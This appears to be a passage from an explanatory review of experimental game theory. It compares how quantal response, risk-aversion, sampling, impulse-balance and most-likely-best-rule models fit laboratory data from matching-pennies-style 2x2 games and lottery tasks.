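Sixteen subjects played each version for 56 to 64 rounds. With X = 1, they chose both actions about equally often, as predicted. With X = 9, they chose U 60% of the time and L 26%. McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber found similar rates in 2000, 64% for U and 24% for L.

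Quantal response equilibrium explains why U becomes more common: a larger prize increases the loss from choosing D by mistake. But the model overstates the effect in the data from 2000, where it predicts 72% for U. Risk aversion alone predicts no effect on U, because player 2 can get only 0 or 1, so the curvature of player 2's utility makes no difference. A model that combines the two predicts 65% for U and 26% for L.

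Goeree and colleagues estimated r at 0.42 for Ochs's games, 0.43 for McKelvey and co-authors' games, and 0.44 for their own. This agreement is better evidence for risk aversion than the close fit in any one game. The estimated rate of mistakes varied much more, perhaps partly because the experiments paid subjects in different ways.

One of these estimates is hard to reconcile with the classical view of risk aversion. Ochs paid his subjects in lottery tickets for a fixed cash prize. Each extra ticket adds the same amount to the chance of winning, so an expected-utility maximizer should be risk-neutral over tickets, however concave their utility of money. The estimate for his subjects should therefore have been close to zero. Goeree and colleagues conclude that the procedure failed to make people risk-neutral.

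### Caution about the opponent

Beggs offers another explanation, that people treat a risk created by an opponent differently from a lottery with known odds. He cites a 1995 finding by Amos Tversky and Craig Fox that baseball fans would rather bet on baseball games than on chance events with similar probabilities. In his model, a player averages payoffs over their own mixture, as in the equilibrium of Mazumdar and colleagues, and applies a concave utility function to the average against each of the opponent's moves. The player maximizes

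Σ σ(b) · u(average payoff against b), summed over the opponent's moves b,

where σ(b) is the probability of b. The function u has constant relative risk aversion, with one parameter r. Players never make mistakes.

In Ochs's game, this predicts odds of U against D of X^(r(1−r)/(1+r²)) to 1, and odds of L against R of X^((r−1)/(1+r²)) to 1. If r is between 0 and 1, a larger prize makes U more common and L less common, as in the experiments. Player 2 does not switch entirely to R, because playing L some of the time insures against D.

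The table compares the models, fitted separately to each of the three data sets. Each cell gives the percentage of U, then of L.

| | Ochs, X = 9 | McKelvey and co-authors, X = 9 | Safe and risky actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 60, 26 | 64, 24 | 47, 65 |
| Nash, expected money | 50, 10 | 50, 10 | 53, 47 |
| Quantal response | 65, 27 | 72, 12 | 53, 47 |
| Quantal response with risk aversion | 59, 26 | 65, 26 | 47, 65 |
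| Caution about the opponent only | 61, 26 | 61, 25 | 42, 63 |

Beggs's one-parameter model fits about as well as the two-parameter model with mistakes and risk aversion. His estimates of r are stable, at 0.43, 0.41 and 0.48.

If players regard the opponent's behavior as ambiguous, these results also count against another model of ambiguity in games, by Jürgen Eichberger and David Kelsey, in which players give extra weight to the best and worst payoffs of each action. In any mixed equilibrium of that model, player 1 chooses U half the time, whatever the prize.

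### Five theories and twelve games

A model that fits three similar games may do worse on others. Selten and Chmura (2008), in *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2x2-Games*, ran a much larger comparison with 864 students at the University of Bonn. Each student played one of twelve games for 200 rounds, in a fixed role and against changing opponents from a group of eight. They earned about €24 on average. The researchers compared Nash equilibrium, quantal response equilibrium and three other concepts:

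- Payoff-sampling equilibrium is Osborne and Rubinstein's sampling equilibrium, with several tests of each action.
- In an action-sampling equilibrium, players observe several past moves by opponents and choose the best response to that sample.
- In an impulse balance equilibrium, players feel drawn towards the other action whenever it would have paid more, and losses count double. A loss is a payoff below the amount that the player could have guaranteed with a single action. The average pull in each direction is equal.

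Selten and Chmura ranked impulse balance first by fit, followed by payoff sampling, action sampling, quantal response and Nash. Payoff sampling fitted best with six tests of each action, and action sampling fitted best with seven observations.

Selten and Chmura's ranking of the five concepts contained errors. Brunner, Camerer and Goeree (2011), in *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2 X 2 Games: Comment*, reanalyzed the data and found that Nash equilibrium clearly fits worst and the other four concepts fit about equally well. The original quantal response predictions had been much too close to Nash. In the first game, for example, subjects chose L 69% of the time, and the Nash prediction is 91%. Selten and Chmura's fitted quantal response prediction was 88%, and Beggs's later estimate of that prediction is 63%.

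Selten, Chmura and Goerg (2011), in *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2x2 Games: Reply*, accepted the corrections but not the conclusion that the four concepts are equally good. In their new tests across all the games, payoff sampling fitted better than quantal response at the 5% significance level, and action sampling did so at the 10% level. No comparison favored quantal response. The sampling equilibrium did at least as well as its main rivals and clearly better than Nash.

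The two groups also disagreed about why impulse balance does well. Brunner and colleagues found that when losses also get extra weight in the other non-Nash concepts, those concepts outperform impulse balance on data from earlier experiments. Selten and colleagues replied that the same change makes both sampling concepts fit the twelve games worse.

Beggs's model does badly on these games. Six of them are constant-sum games, in which the players' payoffs always add up to the same total. Each player's Nash mixture then gives that player the same average payoff against either of the opponent's moves, so a player who ignores the risk from their own mixing faces no risk. Beggs's model therefore predicts Nash play, but subjects in the role of player 2 departed far from it in several games. They lost little by doing so because player 1's choices were close to the Nash mixture, and quantal response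 equilibrium allows for mistakes with small losses. When Beggs adds risk aversion to quantal response equilibrium, the estimate of r is only 0.16, compared with 0.42 to 0.44 in the earlier games.

The twelve games also form six pairs, which allow a test that does not depend on fitted parameters. The second game in each pair adds a constant to player 1's payoffs in column R and to player 2's payoffs in row U. Players cannot affect whether they receive their own bonus, so the expected gain from switching actions stays the same. Nash equilibrium with risk-neutral players, action sampling and logit quantal response all predict the same play in both games. But in the first pair, the subjects chose L 69% of the time without the bonus and 56% with it. Beggs rejects equal play in four of the six pairs, although he warns that correlation between the subjects' choices may exaggerate such differences.

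### Counting the parameters

Mazumdar and colleagues also use these data. They look for parameter values at which a risk-averse quantal response equilibrium reproduces the average play in thirteen games, the twelve from Bonn and the one with safe and risky actions. They report a match to within 1% in every game, with parameters that also satisfy their condition for the equilibrium to be easy to compute.

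Each game has two observed frequencies, one per player. The model has four parameters, a degree of risk aversion and a rate of mistakes for each player. The table compares this fit with the others.

| Model and data | Adjustable parameters | Observed frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff sampling, twelve games | 1 | 24 |
| Caution about the opponent only, McKelvey and co-authors' four games | 1 | 8 |
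| Quantal response with risk aversion, the same four games | 2 | 8 |
| Quantal response with risk aversion, safe and risky actions | 2 | 2 |
| Risk-averse quantal response, thirteen games | 52 | 26 |

The two rates of mistakes can account for most of the fit. Suppose a player chooses an action 65% of the time and would gain by choosing it more often if there were no penalty for being predictable. The penalty increases as the player moves away from an even split, so some penalty strength makes 65% the best choice. Each player's frequency can then be matched separately, and many values of the risk parameters fit equally well.

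In the game with safe and risky actions, R had a higher expected payoff for player 2 than L (201 cents against 181), given how player 1 actually played, but player 2 chose L 65% of the time. No rate of mistakes can explain this without risk aversion.

The exercise supports Mazumdar and colleagues' claim that the equilibria their method can compute are varied enough to include what people do on average. It does not show that people choose this way, or how risk-averse they are. The precision is also less impressive than it sounds, because Mazumdar and colleagues note deviations of 2% between about 20 runs of their algorithm.

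A better test would estimate the parameters from some games and use them to predict play in others. Parameters for these models often do not carry over to other games. Selten and colleagues point out that the best sample size ranged from 1 to 12 for action sampling and from 1 to 6 for payoff sampling across four sets of estimates by Brunner and colleagues.

### The most-likely-best rule

These experiments provide some evidence about the risk-averse equilibrium (RAE) of Yekkehkhany and colleagues, though they were not designed to test it. When payoffs are fixed, the only feature of them that matters under the most-likely-best rule is which action pays more against each opposing move. All the games in this section therefore reduce to ordinary matching pennies, and in the only RAE both players choose each action with probability one half.

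In Ochs's game the split should stay even however large the prize is, but player 2 chose L only 26% of the time when X = 9. In all twelve Bonn games, Nash equilibrium is closer to the average play than an even split is. The average squared distance from the observed frequencies is about 0.025 for Nash and 0.095 for the even split. People respond to the size of payoffs as well as their order.

The lottery task is a fairer test of RAE than these games, because the rule is meant for one or a few rounds. Subjects played the games for many rounds but received the result of only one lottery choice. The risky lottery paid more than the safe one whenever it paid 370 cents, which happened with probability p. Someone who follows the most-likely-best rule would choose the safe lottery when p was below one half and the risky one when it was above, making four or five safe choices out of ten. Of the 78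 subjects whom Goeree and colleagues classified, 28 made four or five safe choices and 39 made more, choosing the safe lottery even when the risky one was more likely to pay more.

In another kind of experiment, subjects repeatedly guess which of two lights will come on and earn a small reward for each correct guess. If the blue light comes on 60% of the time, always guessing blue is the best strategy under both expected payoff and the most-likely-best rule. Many subjects instead guess blue about 60% of the time, which psychologists call probability matching.

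A player who tests each guess once and splits ties evenly would guess blue with probability 0.6, which is exact matching. The test of blue succeeds and the test of green fails with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The tests tie with probability 0.48, and the player picks blue in half of those cases, which adds 0.24. Beggs shows that his model also predicts exact matching if u is logarithmic, so the experiment does not show which explanation is right.

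### Playing once and playing often

The argument for RAE assumes that people choose, or should choose, differently when they play only once. A well-known anecdote from the economist Paul Samuelson supports this. In 1963 he described offering a colleague a bet on a coin toss, to win $200 or lose $100. The colleague refused the single bet but was willing to accept 100 of them.

The most-likely-best rule comes close to predicting this. It is indifferent to a single bet, which beats refusing exactly half the time, but it favors taking 100 bets, which lose money less than 0.1% of the time. However, the colleague explained that losing $100 would hurt more than winning $200 would please, which is loss aversion. Samuelson proved that an expected-utility maximizer who would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth they might reach should also refuse the whole series.

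The evidence from games does not show a large difference in risk aversion between one-shot and repeated play. Goeree and Holt estimated r = 0.44 from 37 games that subjects played only once, the same value that Goeree and colleagues found for the ten-round game with safe and risky actions. *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions* reports more one-shot games. Each has one version in which people play much as Nash equilibrium predicts and another, with different payoffs, in which they do not. Goeree and Holt attribute the departures to unequal payoffs and to players' imprecise guesses about what others will do.

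Experience affects play. In the Bonn games, Selten and Chmura found that four of the five concepts, including Nash, fitted the last 100 rounds better than the first 100, while the fifth, impulse balance, fitted both halves equally well. In the light-guessing experiments, subjects who get extensive feedback and large rewards slowly move towards always guessing the more likely light. First-time players may therefore be further than experienced players from every equilibrium, including RAE.

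The size of the stakes may matter more than the number of rounds. Holt and Laury (2002), in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, gave subjects a similar list of lottery choices and found that most were risk-averse even when only a few dollars were at stake. They then multiplied all the payoffs by 20, 50 or 90. Subjects became much more risk-averse when the larger payoffs were real, but hardly changed their choices when the payoffs were hypothetical. Constant relative risk aversion, which both Beggs and Goeree et al. assume, cannot explain this change. An estimate of r from a game played for a few dollars is therefore likely to be too low for a small firm that has staked most of its money on one phone.
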